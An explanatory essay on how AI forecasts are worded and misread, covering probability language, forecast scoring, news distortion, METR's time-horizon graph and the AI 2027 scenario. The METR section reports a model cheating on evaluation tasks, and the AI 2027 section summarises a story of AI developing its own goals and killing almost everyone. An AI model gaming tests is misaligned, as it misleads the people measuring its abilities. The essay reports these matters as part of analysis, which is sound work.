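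Much of the argument was about whether win probabilities keep people from voting. Players in the game, who had to pay a dollar to vote, voted 3.4% less when one side's chance was 20 points above even. Oleg Urminsky and Lucy Shen found no significant effect on intention to vote, though Gelman thought their sample was too small to tell us much. Their other results are more useful for AI forecasts. In a study of 1,163 people during the 2016 campaign, those who saw Hillary Clinton's chance of winning expected her to get 60.5% of the vote, well above the forecast share of 52.6%. Those who saw the forecast vote share underestimated her chance of winning. Urminsky and Shen also found that chances led to more extreme beliefs than margins did in studies that included sports betting, film ratings and balls drawn from an urn, so the effect isn't limited to politics.

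Some of the difficulty is mathematical. Gelman gives the example of a candidate polling at 52%, with a standard error of 2 points. Journalists used to call that a statistical dead heat, but the candidate has an 84% chance of winning the vote. A small lead gives a high probability of winning if the uncertainty is also small, so people who see only the probability can't tell how large the lead is.

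People could misread AI forecasts in a similar way. A high probability that AI will pass some threshold by 2030 doesn't imply that AI will pass it by much, or that the consequences will be large. Someone could be 95% sure that AI will raise a country's productivity by at least 1% while thinking it very unlikely to raise it by 10%. If people read this forecast as they read the one for the Senate race, they will expect AI to transform the economy. The effect may be weaker for AI, though. Westwood and colleagues suggest that people fall back on vote shares because they normally think about elections that way, and most people have no such familiar scale for AI.

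### When 50% means "no idea"

When surveys ask people for the probability of an unlikely event, such as dying from breast cancer, suspiciously many answer 50%. In two studies, Fischhoff and Bruine de Bruin (1999, *Fifty-fifty=50%?*) found that this "blip" appeared when people could give any number and disappeared when they chose from a scale with the options marked. Apparently some people were using 50% for "fifty-fifty", meaning they had no idea. Bruine de Bruin, Fischbeck and colleagues (2002, *What Number is "Fifty-Fifty"?*) therefore took the excess 50% answers to mean "I don't know" and looked for a way to redistribute them over the other numbers. Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2012, *Measuring risk perceptions*) note that people can judge probabilities validly but still use 50% too often.

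These studies cover what people mean when they *say* 50%, not how they understand it when they hear it. But if many people use 50% for "I don't know", some of them presumably hear it that way too. That would be a particular problem for AI timelines, because a median date is a 50% forecast. Rivera, the invented forecaster with a median in 2030, could say that she gives her milestone a 50% chance by August of that year. A listener might conclude that she has no idea when it will arrive. But her views are quite definite. She gives it 35% by the end of 2028 and 85% by the end of 2040, and a person with no idea would have no reason to name 2030 rather than 2060.

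Clark's 60% is probably less prone to this misreading, because people don't often say "sixty-forty" to mean they don't know. The blip could also distort polls that ask the public for the chance of some AI disaster and let people type in any number, since two people who both type 50 could have very different beliefs.

### "There is a 60% probability" and "I am 60% certain"

Clark presented his forecast as his own belief, while Axios reported a "60%+ chance" of the event. The number is the same, but people interpret the two forms differently. Løhre and Teigen (2016), in *There is a 60% probability, but I am 70% certain*, compared impersonal statements, such as "there is a 60% probability", with personal ones, such as "I am 60% certain". People thought estimates of how long a task would take were more reliable in the impersonal form, and they needed a lower percentage in that form to justify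 advising a course of action. In conversations about football, they took the personal form as a sign of personal interest and expected its percentage to be about 10% higher.

Some of these comparisons changed two things at once, as Fox and Ülkümen (2017), in *Comment on Løhre & Teigen (2016)*, pointed out. Going from "I am 60% certain" to "there is a 60% probability" removes the speaker, but it also replaces "certain" with "probability". Fox and Ülkümen separated the two changes by asking 192 people online to rate eight sentences about an 80% chance of rain. The scale ran from 1, for the speaker's own subjective opinion, to 4, for objective facts, computation or consensus:

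| Personal | Rating | Impersonal | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I am 80% certain" | 2.22 | "It is 80% certain" | 3.04 |
| "I am 80% sure" | 2.08 | "It is 80% sure" | 2.89 |
| "I think there is an 80% probability" | 2.01 | "There is an 80% probability" | 3.12 |
| "I'd say there is an 80% chance" | 1.81 | "There is an 80% chance" | 3.01 |

Removing the speaker raised the rating by about one point on average. Using "probability" or "chance" instead of "certain" or "sure" made no significant difference to the rating overall, but it did make people slightly more inclined to think that the speaker was reasoning from how often such signs had led to rain in the past.

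This finding should carry over to AI forecasts, since it depends only on a few words at the start of a sentence, and the mistake could be more serious there. A weather service that announces an 80% chance of rain bases the number on computation and a long record. Nobody has a record of how often AI systems learn to train their successors, and Clark reached his 60% by judgement. Readers who see "there is a 60% chance" may imagine a calculation or a consensus that does not exist. They would be less likely to do so if the writer had kept "Clark thinks".

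### What can happen and what will happen

If a batch of laptop batteries lasts between 1.5 and 3.5 hours, people tend to complete the sentence "It is possible that a battery will last … hours" with a high number or even the maximum, although few batteries last that long. Teigen, Juanchich and Filkuková report this in *Verbal Probabilities*, and also found that speakers associate "certain" with low durations. In similar tasks that Juanchich describes, people used "will" for the minimum outcome, which had only a 5–10% chance of being the exact result. They presumably meant that a battery will last at least that long.

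Statements about what "can" happen tend to describe outcomes at the extreme end of the range, but listeners do not seem to allow for this. The subtitle of *Can > Will* (Teigen and Filkuková, 2013) describes predictions of what can happen as "extreme, but believed to be probable". A speaker may choose "could" because an outcome is the most dramatic one still possible, while the listener takes it to mean the outcome is fairly likely.

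Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 10% chance of fully automated AI research by 2028, a 50% chance by 2035 and a 90% chance by 2060. If she talks about AI the way people talk about batteries, she will say it "could" happen by 2028. This is true, but listeners may think she expects it around then. Participants in the battery experiments could at least see the whole range, and therefore how unusual the maximum was, while people who read one sentence about AI in a newspaper see only the 2028 date.

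The battery results also affect how to read Anthropic's forecast that powerful AI could arrive by early 2027. Redwood Research took "could" to mean a probability over 25%. If Anthropic's staff used the word as the participants did, that reading was too high. But they may have written "could" to sound cautious about something they thought quite likely, and we can't tell which from the word alone.

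How people read these words may also depend on whether the outcome is desirable. Filkuková and Teigen, in *Interpretations of "can" and "will" in Consumer Communication About Risks and Benefits*, asked people in five experiments how common various effects of cosmetics, drugs and other products were. Participants thought that harmful side effects that "can" happen were more frequent than intended benefits that "can" happen. Without a new test, I would not expect this result to carry over to AI disasters that "could" happen, because participants were estimating how many users of a product have a side effect, and a one-off disaster has no such group of users.

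### How likely is "likely"?

Forecasters often avoid numbers altogether, which can cause misunderstandings. In 1951, the office of Sherman Kent, who oversaw intelligence estimates at the CIA, called an invasion of Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". Kent meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour, but when he asked the colleagues who had agreed on the phrase, their odds ranged from about 20% to 80%. Ten years later, President Kennedy's military advisers told him that a plan to overthrow the Cuban government had a "fair chance" of success. According to a well-known account, whoever wrote the phrase had meant only about 25%, but Kennedy took it more positively and approved what became the failed Bay of Pigs invasion.

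People today disagree about what these phrases mean about as much as Kent's colleagues did. Participants in a recent forecasting workshop took a "fair chance" to mean anything from 15% to 75%, with a median of 60%. In a survey of about 1,700 people, most answers for a "real possibility" fell between roughly 20% and 80%. Kent wanted analysts to be explicit about their confidence. Baruch Fischhoff writes in *Communicating Uncertainty*, an article in *Issues in Science and Technology*, that reluctance to do so largely persists, both in intelligence and in other fields.

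Nothing suggests that these words are clearer when the subject is AI, and they may be vaguer. People interpret them according to context, including the severity of the consequences, so the same person may assign different probabilities to an "unlikely" extinction and an "unlikely" delay to a new chatbot. David Budescu and his colleagues have tested ways to narrow the range of interpretations in climate reports, such as printing numbers beside the words.

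Many people now also read forecasts in chatbot summaries, and chatbots don't always use these words as people do. *We studied chatbots and language and saw a huge problem* (Kejriwal, 2026) describes a study in *npj Complexity* that compared the percentages people and language models attach to words such as "maybe" and "almost certain". People and models mostly agreed about extremes such as "impossible" but diverged sharply on hedges such as "maybe". The models' estimates also often shifted when the researchers changed "he" to "she" in a prompt or switched the language from English to Chinese.

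Fortune ran Kejriwal's article under a headline claiming that chatbots "mean 80% when they say 'likely' but humans hear 65%". Kejriwal gives those numbers only as an example of what "might" happen. If they were accurate, a chatbot could summarize a forecaster's 80% as "likely", and a reader could take that to mean 65%. The reverse could also happen if a columnist wrote "likely" to mean 65% and a chatbot turned the word into 80%.

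We don't know how far this applies to current chatbots. *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (Tang, Shen and Kejriwal, 2024) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and ERNIE-4, which are several generations old. It is apparently an early version of the same study. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 matched people on some English expressions but not others. When given statistics and asked to choose the right word, GPT-4 was fairly consistent but made a significant number of mistakes. The problem doesn't arise when a chatbot keeps the number, but neither version covers summaries of forecasts, so we don't know how often chatbots replace numbers with words.

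### Was the forecast right?

The wording of a forecast still affects how people judge it once the outcome is known. In a talk about his career, Teigen (2025) described an experiment in which one forecaster said it was "possible" that the oil price would reach $20 and another said it was "not quite certain". Although "not quite certain" suggests a higher probability, two-thirds of people who were told that the price had reached $20 thought the forecaster who said "possible" was more right. He had used a positive phrase, so he seemed to be on the right track. Similarly, someone who says today that AI "could" automate its own research by 2028 will look perceptive if it does, and if it doesn't, can say they only called it possible.

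People also like forecasters to be definite. Gideon Keren and Karl Halvor Teigen described this preference in 2001, and later experiments suggest that it arises because people take a high probability as a sign that the forecaster is confident and has done a deeper analysis. People also tend to turn moderate probabilities into a yes or a no, so they read 60% as a "yes" and judge the forecaster wrong if the event doesn't happen. An Italian meteorologist told Gigerenzer's team that journalists convert the percentages he and his colleagues provide into "it will rain or it will not rain". Westwood and colleagues suspect that the same habit explains why so many people accused forecasters of "getting it wrong" in 2016.

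The Brier score, where lower is better, treats a 60% forecast differently. Take ten unrelated events, six of which happen, and four forecasters who each give the same probability to all ten:

| Probability given to every event | Score for an event that happens | Score for an event that does not | Average over all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.33 |
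| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0.40 |

The 60% forecaster has the best record of the four, although a newspaper could list four events that she got "wrong". She is also perfectly calibrated, meaning that the events happened as often as her probabilities implied. If all ten had happened, we would have reason to suspect her 60% was too low. But judged on only one of the six events that happened, the 90% forecaster looks far better than she does (0.01 against 0.16), and the one who claimed to be certain looks better still.

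Calibration is only part of forecasting skill. A fifth forecaster who gave 90% to the six events that happened and 10% to the other four would have an average score of 0.01, because she could also tell which events were likely to happen. The 60% forecaster couldn't tell them apart, so her average is barely better than if she had answered 50% every time.

Even ten events are too few to check calibration. If each event has a 60% chance, there is only a 25% chance that exactly six will happen, and a 37% chance that five or fewer will. Suppose one forecaster's "60%" events happen 60% of the time, and another's happen only 50% of the time. We would need about 150 such forecasts from each to have an 80% chance of detecting that the second forecaster is miscalibrated, and only a 5% chance of wrongly concluding that the first is.

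We can learn more from a single outcome if the forecasts are far apart. Suppose one forecaster gives a milestone 60%, another gives it 10%, and we start out thinking each is equally likely to have the right probability. If the milestone arrives on time, we should be 86% confident in the first forecaster's number (0.6 ÷ 0.7). If it doesn't, we should be 69% confident in the second's (0.9 ÷ 1.3), which is a smaller shift. If the second forecaster had said 50% instead, neither outcome would move our confidence more than six percentage points from even.

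Fischhoff makes a similar point about experts in general. Some, like weather forecasters, know how much they know, while others are more confident than they should be. We can find out which are which only if they state their confidence explicitly and somebody compares it with events. That comparison requires many results. Weather forecasters get a new one every day, and the geopolitical tournaments had more than 500 questions. But US presidential elections come every four years, and Grimmer, Knox and Westwood (2024) argue in *Assessing the Reliability of Probabilistic US Presidential Election Forecasts May Take Decades* that this is far too rare to show who is good at forecasting them.

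The first AI system to train its own successor will appear only once, if at all. We could get more evidence by scoring the same forecaster on smaller questions about AI, such as next year's benchmark results, but ten of those would provide less than ten unrelated events would. If they all depend on whether models keep improving at the present rate, most will turn out the same way, and a forecaster who gets all ten right may have been right only about that rate.

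## What do headlines and social media posts do to a forecast?

In most of those experiments, people read a forecast in the researchers' exact words. Outside the laboratory, most people hear about a forecast from a headline, a post or a friend, after somebody has shortened it. Researchers have measured several stages of this process using news about health, crime and politics. For AI, a well-documented case is a graph by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. The graph records past results, but many people read it as a forecast.

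### Passing a message along

Moussaïd, Brighton and Gaissmaier (2015) studied what happens to news of a risk as people repeat it. In *The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains*, they set up 15 chains of up to ten people. The first person in each chain read media articles about the benefits and harms of triclosan, a common but controversial antibacterial agent. That person discussed the chemical with the second, who discussed it with the third, and so on.

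In a typical chain, the first person mentioned 30 pieces of information. Thirteen reached the next conversation and only three reached the last, all distorted. People further down the chain added seven new pieces, two of which reached the end. The chains' messages also became less alike. On average, 53% of the information in one chain's message was missing from another's at the start, and 87% was missing by the tenth person.

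The tone of the message lasted through retelling better than the facts did. Negative statements disappeared more slowly than positive ones. People who thought triclosan was dangerous tended to drop the reassuring parts, though the correlation was weak (0.25). Listeners' opinions moved towards the tone of what they had heard (a correlation of 0.55). Moussaïd and colleagues also argue that retelling can push whole populations to extremes, but they base this on computer simulations with up to 50 retellings, and their chains of real people stopped at ten.

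After the first two people, each piece of information had about a 20% chance of disappearing at every retelling. If the same were true of the six parts of Rivera's forecast, all six would survive one retelling only 26% of the time, and three retellings about 2% of the time. A journalist with the original on screen should do much better than someone repeating a conversation from memory. But once one writer drops the condition or the definition, later writers can't restore it unless they go back to the source. If people retell AI forecasts the way they retold the news about triclosan, the claim that AI is coming soon will also survive more retellings than the condition that no government halts training.

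### Exaggeration before the news

Much of the exaggeration that scientists often blame on journalists is already in the press release. In *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press*, Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014) compared 462 press releases from 20 leading British universities with the research papers behind them and with 668 news stories. They looked for advice that went further than the paper's, causal claims based only on correlations, and conclusions about humans drawn from studies of animals or cells.

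| Kind of exaggeration | Share of press releases with it | Share of news stories with it, if the press release had it | Share of news stories with it, if the press release did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to readers | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Causal claims | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Conclusions about humans | 36% | 86% | 10% |

The researchers distinguished between small changes in wording, ranking "drinking wine might increase cancer risk" below "can increase", and "can increase" below "increases". The retellings of Clark's forecast changed its wording in a similar way, from a system that "could plausibly" build its successor to one that does.

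The table doesn't prove that press releases cause exaggerated news, because press officers and journalists may be tempted to exaggerate the same findings. But the gaps are very large, and journalists who are short of time rely heavily on press releases. Exaggeration also didn't clearly increase coverage. Of the press releases with exaggerated causal claims, 57% led to at least one news story, compared with 50% of the others, and a difference that small could easily be chance. Sumner and colleagues found no sign that caveats put journalists off, as press officers may fear. Universities may have improved since, according to *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* (Bratton, Adams and colleagues, 2020).

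AI forecasters often write their own equivalent of a press release, in a thread on X or the opening lines of a blog post. Clark's own thread was much vaguer than his essay. If journalists treat these like press releases, forecasters have more influence over coverage than they might think.

### Headlines and unopened links

A headline can be true and still mislead people who read the whole article. In *The Effects of Subtle Misinformation in News Headlines*, Ecker, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2014) gave people invented articles. In one, burglaries had risen slightly in the short term but fallen substantially over the long term. Half the readers saw a headline about the main point, "Downward Trend in Burglary Rate", and half saw "Number of Burglaries Going Up". According to Pacific Standard's *Poorly Chosen Headlines Can Hurt Your Memory*, the 51 students averaged 58% on a memory test with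 the first headline and 46% with the second.

The students apparently weren't misled about the burglary trend. A New Yorker article quoted in StatsChat's *How headlines sometimes matter* (2014) explains that the mismatch between headline and article was blatant enough for readers to notice and correct for. The headlines on opinion articles, however, did not change what people remembered, so the effect on reasoning that Ecker and colleagues also report must have come mostly from these articles. Big Think describes how some of them gave equal space to experts and much less credible opponents, under headlines such as "GM Foods may Pose Long-term Health Risks".

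News of an AI forecast is probably closer to the opinion articles, because it consists of one person's judgement and perhaps a critic's reply. Readers can check a headline about burglaries against the figures in the article, but an article about self-improving AI gives them no such figures. They might remember the 60% correctly and still accept the headline's interpretation of it. One experiment on students is not much evidence for this, but slightly misleading headlines also seem to matter outside the laboratory. Walsh's *Study shows impact of misleading headlines from mainstream news* reports research by Jennifer Allen which found that such headlines did more than fake news to slow COVID-19 vaccination in the United States.

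Many people share articles without opening them. *Sharing without clicking on news in social media* (2024), by S. Shyam Sundar and colleagues, analysed more than 35 million Facebook posts containing links from 2017 to 2020. In about 75% of cases, people shared a link without clicking on it first. The data covered links that Americans had shared more than 100 times, according to Penn State, where Sundar works. Some of these people may have read the article elsewhere. The rate for AI forecasts could also be lower, because partisans shared unread links more often than politically neutral users did, and AI forecasts are not usually partisan. But even if the rate were half as high, a large share of the people passing on a story would not see a correction in its fourth paragraph. For example, anyone who shared MindStudio's post about Clark without reading it was passing on only the ambiguous "by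 2028" in its headline.

None of these studies used forecasts about AI. *Media amplification, model source cues, and expectancy violation*, a 2026 experiment, comes closer to the subject. It found that media text stressing the dangers of generative AI made people think the technology was riskier, and that the choice of text accounted for about a fifth of the variation that the other factors did not explain. But the experiment was about using AI for health advice, not about when AI will reach some milestone.

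### What METR's graph plots

The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article, calls METR's graph a "discourse-dominating obsession" among AI researchers, investors and industry watchers. The graph plots AI models' time horizons against their release dates. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's original paper, defines a model's time horizon as the time humans typically take to complete the tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate.

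METR starts with software and research tasks that take a person anywhere from one second to 16 hours. It times skilled professionals on many of the tasks and estimates the time for the rest. AI models then attempt the same tasks, about eight times each according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*. For each model, METR fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the logarithm of the human time, and finds where the curve crosses 50%.

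The curve can be written as

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

where t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's time horizon, and k sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. Take an invented model with a time horizon of four hours and a k of 1:

| Time a skilled person needs | Model's chance of success |
|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 98% |
| 1 hour | 80% |
| 2 hours | 67% |
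| 4 hours | 50% |
| 8 hours | 33% |
| 16 hours | 20% |

The model succeeds at 80% of one-hour tasks, 50% of four-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks, so four hours is not a sharp limit. We could equally well say that the model has an 80% time horizon of one hour, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* shows both the 50% and the 80% figures.

The graph became famous for its trend. The original paper found that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, perhaps faster since 2024. People turn this into a forecast by extending the line. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, had a time horizon of about 110 minutes. Reaching a month of full-time work, or 167 hours, would take about six and a half more doublings. Models would get there in early 2029 if each doubling takes seven months, and in mid-2027 if each takes four. METR's own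 extrapolation of the long-run trend gave a later date, 2030, because o3 was somewhat ahead of that trend. All these dates are for a 50% success rate on tasks like METR's, and anyone who repeats them should include that qualification.

### How four hours of human work becomes four hours of AI work

The invented model has about a 50% chance of completing a software task that takes a skilled person four hours. A writer in a hurry might leave out the 50% and say that the model *can* complete four-hour software tasks. Leaving out "software" as well makes it a claim about work in general. The writer could then easily take the four hours to be the time the AI spends working and write "AI can work alone for four hours," which keeps only the four-hour figure from the original claim.

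Careful publications make some of these changes. The New York Times article describes the measure as the length of task that an AI agent can complete "reliably", although the agent fails half the time at that length. It also introduces the graph by asking how long AI agents "could work before getting stuck", which encourages readers to think of the AI's working time. Epoch AI's page, written for specialists, first says that the figure comes from "the longest task that the model can complete", then describes the real method. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) avoids the misreading by stating that the time horizon is "not a measure of continuous runtime".

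Social media posts also left out that the graph covered only software tasks. In *The latest AI scaling graph*, Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis complain that "literally none of the tweets we saw" considered whether the graph might not apply to other kinds of thinking. One post they quote predicted that within 12 months AI would "do a reasonable job" on most of the messiest cognitive tasks that take over an hour. Marcus and Davis didn't say how many posts they looked at, so we can't tell how common the mistake was.

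They also blamed METR. They thought its technical paper was written mostly responsibly and explained the study's limits carefully, but that METR had dropped those qualifications in its blog and X posts and claimed far more than the study supported. If they are right, the exaggeration began with the organization that did the research, as it did with the universities' press releases.

MIT Technology Review called the graph "the most misunderstood" in AI. Sydney Von Arx, who works at METR, told the magazine that people were reading too much into it in "a bunch of ways". The journalist Derek Thompson, who quotes her, also spoke to METR's staff and then listed several major misunderstandings of the graph.

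METR's employees take the possibility of very rapid progress seriously. The New York Times reporter asked them for the probability that an "intelligence explosion", in which AI models build better and better successors, would start in 2026. Their answers ranged from less than 1% to around 10%. Chris Painter, METR's president, said it was the first year it felt as if AI research "might be automated this year". Someone who had only seen the graph's steep curve on social media might be surprised that the people who made it thought an explosion was unlikely to start that year.

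### What METR corrected

In January 2026, METR published clarifications by one of the original paper's main authors, who thought many people were overstating the precision of the results and drawing conclusions the evidence didn't fully support.

He began with the belief that a time horizon is how long an AI can work independently. It is the amount of human labour that the AI can replace with a 50% success rate. AI models usually finish the tasks they solve much faster than people do, so a model with a four-hour horizon might spend 20 minutes on a task that takes a person four hours. A model could also run for a whole day without achieving anything, which would not increase its time horizon.

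The estimates are also imprecise. METR had estimated the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at around 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The top of that range is 11 times the bottom, or about three and a half doublings. That is 14 months of progress if horizons double every four months, and two years if they double every seven. The author had "no idea" whether the true figure was 3.5 or 6.5 hours, and saw little sense in caring whether a new model was 10% or 20% above the previous best. Comparisons between models are a little more precise than the separate intervals suggest, because models tend to succeed and fail at the same tasks.

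Differences between kinds of work are larger still. In *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), METR applied its method to other fields and found that time horizons in mathematics were fairly similar to those in software. For tasks that involve seeing and using a computer screen, they were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because the models saw poorly. If Claude Opus 4.5 had the same handicap, its five-hour time horizon would shrink to three to seven minutes. The author put Claude 4.5 Sonnet's time horizon for making coffee in the real world at only about two minutes.

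The forum post *Where's my ten minute AGI?* used this variation to explain why AI with a time horizon of about an hour had not automated all the ten-minute jobs in the economy. On one set of simple computer tasks, which took people a median of 112 seconds, the best systems of 2025 scored a little over 40%, while people scored about 73%. Those scores are now out of date, but there is still reason not to assume that a time horizon measured on software work applies to other work.

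A four-hour time horizon also doesn't mean that we can hand over every software task shorter than four hours. METR notes that some tasks are only worth automating if the AI succeeds at least 98% of the time, because mistakes are serious or hard to spot. The invented model reaches 98% only on tasks of five minutes or less, and METR doesn't trust the far end of the curve, where that figure comes from. METR would need about 300 very varied tasks in each band of task length, with hardly any faulty ones, to measure a 99% time horizon. If 2% of the tasks were broken, no model could score above 98%, and every model's 99% time horizon would come out as zero.

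A longer time horizon doesn't reduce human work proportionally. An AI that needs help half as often will probably fail in more complicated ways, so each failure takes longer to fix. METR had already found that test results can differ greatly from the time saved at work. In its randomised trial published in 2025, software developers thought AI tools had made them about 20% faster, but the tools had made them 19% slower. In early 2026 METR estimated that the tools were probably speeding developers up by about 20%, a modest gain compared with a time horizon that had grown roughly sixfold in nine months.

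METR's last warning matters most for people who use the graph to predict the future. Nobody knows exactly what a three-year time horizon would mean. The AI might replace someone on a three-year project who gets regular feedback from a manager, or someone who gets none. METR's tasks can't show which, because none involves a conversation with a person. Forecasters also have to decide whether each doubling of the time horizon will be easier than the one before. In the AI Futures Project's model, changing that assumption can move the forecast for the first fully automated coder from 2028 to 2050.

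### Does the graph measure the right thing?

Someone who thinks a time horizon is how long an AI works can correct the mistake by reading the definition. But a better headline wouldn't resolve the objections of the many critics who understand the definition and think METR measured the wrong thing, or measured it badly.

Marcus and Davis argue that the vertical axis "doesn't make much sense" because how long a task takes a person depends on many things that need not make it hard for an AI. For example, people take longer to count the words in a longer passage, and longer still if the alphabet is unfamiliar. Marcus and Davis suggest that one could probably find some tasks that take people 30 seconds on average, and others that take 20 minutes, where GPT-4 succeeds at half of each. GPT-4's time horizon would then depend on the choice of tasks.

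METR partly accepts this. It says that different reasonable collections of tasks could lead to quite different trends, and that it can't explain why, on a test of paid freelance programming work, a task's price didn't correlate with a model's success rate. (We would expect more expensive tasks to take people longer.) But Marcus and Davis' example doesn't show that human time is useless as a measure. If AI models generally do worse on software tasks that take people longer, METR can use human time to compare them on those tasks, even though it would be meaningless for songwriting.

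Other critics accept the axis but distrust the data. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* calls the tasks contrived and says METR timed an "exceedingly small, biased sample" of its peers. The forum post *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 of METR's tasks took people between one and four hours, the range that mattered for the best models of 2025. The topics of those tasks were public, so a company could raise its model's score, even by accident, by training on similar work. A commenter replied that noise in the current scores is a poor argument against a six-year trend that has also appeared in other datasets.

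METR gives much the same reply. It stands by the long-run doubling time of six to seven months and never considered the exact figure for any one model the important result. Time horizons have grown by a factor of thousands since 2019, so even large errors in the estimates for single models hardly change the slope. If GPT-2's time horizon were three seconds instead of half a second, the trend would be about the same.

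Later analyses mostly support this defence. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) re-examined how long people take to do the tasks. METR had used only successful attempts and treated their times as exact. But if somebody gives up after six hours, the task probably takes most people longer than that. Including such failures raised the models' time horizons by 28–47%, and a consistent error in the human times as large as the differences between individual people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. The doubling time always changed by less than 10%. However, ErnestScribbler couldn't check whether METR had given the harder tasks to more skilled people. If it had, the long tasks would look shorter than they are, and the doubling time could be wrong too.

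Some corrections lower the estimates instead. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) estimates that allowing for noise in the task lengths might reduce the best models' time horizons by about 30%, though the reduction could plausibly be anywhere from zero to 60%. Excluding the public tasks, about 15% of the total, cut the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 by 40%, although its high scores on those tasks seemed legitimate. So even someone who reads the graph correctly should not rely on a single model's figure.

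AI can improve by unequal steps even when its time horizon doubles at a steady rate. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) analysed results for 26 AI models on 228 tasks and found that the models had hardly more trouble with 30-minute tasks than with two-minute ones, but that beyond 30 minutes, longer tasks were steadily harder. Moving from a time horizon of three minutes to one of 30 minutes was therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases and look identical on a graph where every doubling has the same height. This is a concern for people who extend the line into the future, because part of the past growth was in the easier range below 30 minutes.

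Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares METR's graph with data on how people at OpenAI and Google use AI in their work. Between June and October 2026, the length of task that AI could handle inside OpenAI at an 80% success rate grew far more slowly than extrapolations of the graph implied. Despite the title, this is mainly evidence against those extrapolations. METR's measurements could all be correct for tidy tasks that a computer can grade, while progress on messy work is slower. Naam says that the graph measures performance on a benchmark, and he credits METR with understanding the gap between the benchmark and real work.

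### One model with three time horizons

When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the result depended mostly on what to do about cheating:

| Treatment of attempts in which the model cheated | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given, beyond the reliable range |

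In working time, these estimates come to about a day and a half, nearly two weeks and nearly seven weeks. The upper limit of 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work, is so high because discarding the attempts that involved cheating left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR did not consider any of the three estimates a robust measurement, but someone could still post "OpenAI's new model can do 270-hour tasks" and cite METR. A rival could instead post "11 hours", which follows METR's usual rule but would be misleading without the interval.

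In November 2026, METR released a new version of the graph alongside *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities are "getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, says METR added tasks that take people far longer than the old ones and some that are more open-ended. It also says the original graph showed a doubling every four months, although the original paper gave a figure of about seven.

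Some of the new tasks depended on judgement, which companies can't easily train into a model because no computer can mark the answers. METR asked AI models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Designing tests is part of AI research, so an AI with a very long time horizon on software tasks could still lack some of what it needs to build its successor without people.

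## Why was AI 2027 read as a firm prediction for 2027?

*AI 2027* was a forecast, unlike METR's graph, but its authors wrote it as a story set in particular years, and many readers thought they expected superhuman AI by the year in the title. None of the authors had a median estimate that early. When they published later dates at the end of 2025, several newspapers reported that the end of humanity had been delayed.

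### A story set in the most likely year

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes, often month by month, how AI might overtake people. An invented company called OpenBrain builds AI agents that are good at AI research and uses them to build better ones. In the scenario, an AI that outdoes the best human programmers arrives in March 2027, one that outdoes human AI researchers in August, and superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task, in December. The story has two endings. In one, AI kills almost everyone in mid-2030. In the other, the company slows down for long enough to keep its AI under human control.

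The team originally chose 2027 as a median rather than a mode, since it was Daniel Kokotajlo's median when they began the first draft in early 2024. In February 2025 he moved his median to 2028, though he still thought 2027 was the most likely year. He later explained that the team had considered setting the story a year later, but that rewriting it would have taken a lot of time without changing the implications much. In *Introducing AI 2027*, the launch post on Astral Codex Ten, co-author Scott Alexander wrote that "it would be annoying to change".

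Eli Lifland's median for AGI was 2031, and Alexander put his own median and those of Kokotajlo's other colleagues in the later 2020s or early 2030s. He suggested thinking of the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning there was roughly a four in five chance that events would go more slowly.

Those odds cover only the overall pace, and many of the story's details were individually unlikely. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, a podcast interview, Lifland recalled giving perhaps 10% or 20% to the particular goals that the story's AI develops. He also explained why a story made only of likely events would be misleading. Suppose there is a 3% chance each month that something extraordinary happens. An author who always picks the most likely outcome for each month will write 30 months without a surprise, but the chance of at least one surprise in that time is 60% (1 − 0.97³⁰). Lifland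 thought he and his colleagues had probably included too few surprises.

### Where the authors disclosed the difference

Readers could find out that 2027 was not the authors' median date for AGI. *AI 2027* calls its scenario their "best guess" in the second sentence, with a footnote explaining that their median was "somewhat longer" and that the story depicted "something like our mode". Alexander subtitled his launch post "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". Kokotajlo had announced his new median online in February, and he recalls explaining the difference between a median and a mode to Kevin Roose, who wrote about the project for the New York Times. The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025), a reprint of Roose's column, describes *AI 2027* as a "detailed fictional scenario" of what "could happen", under a headline that calls it a forecast.

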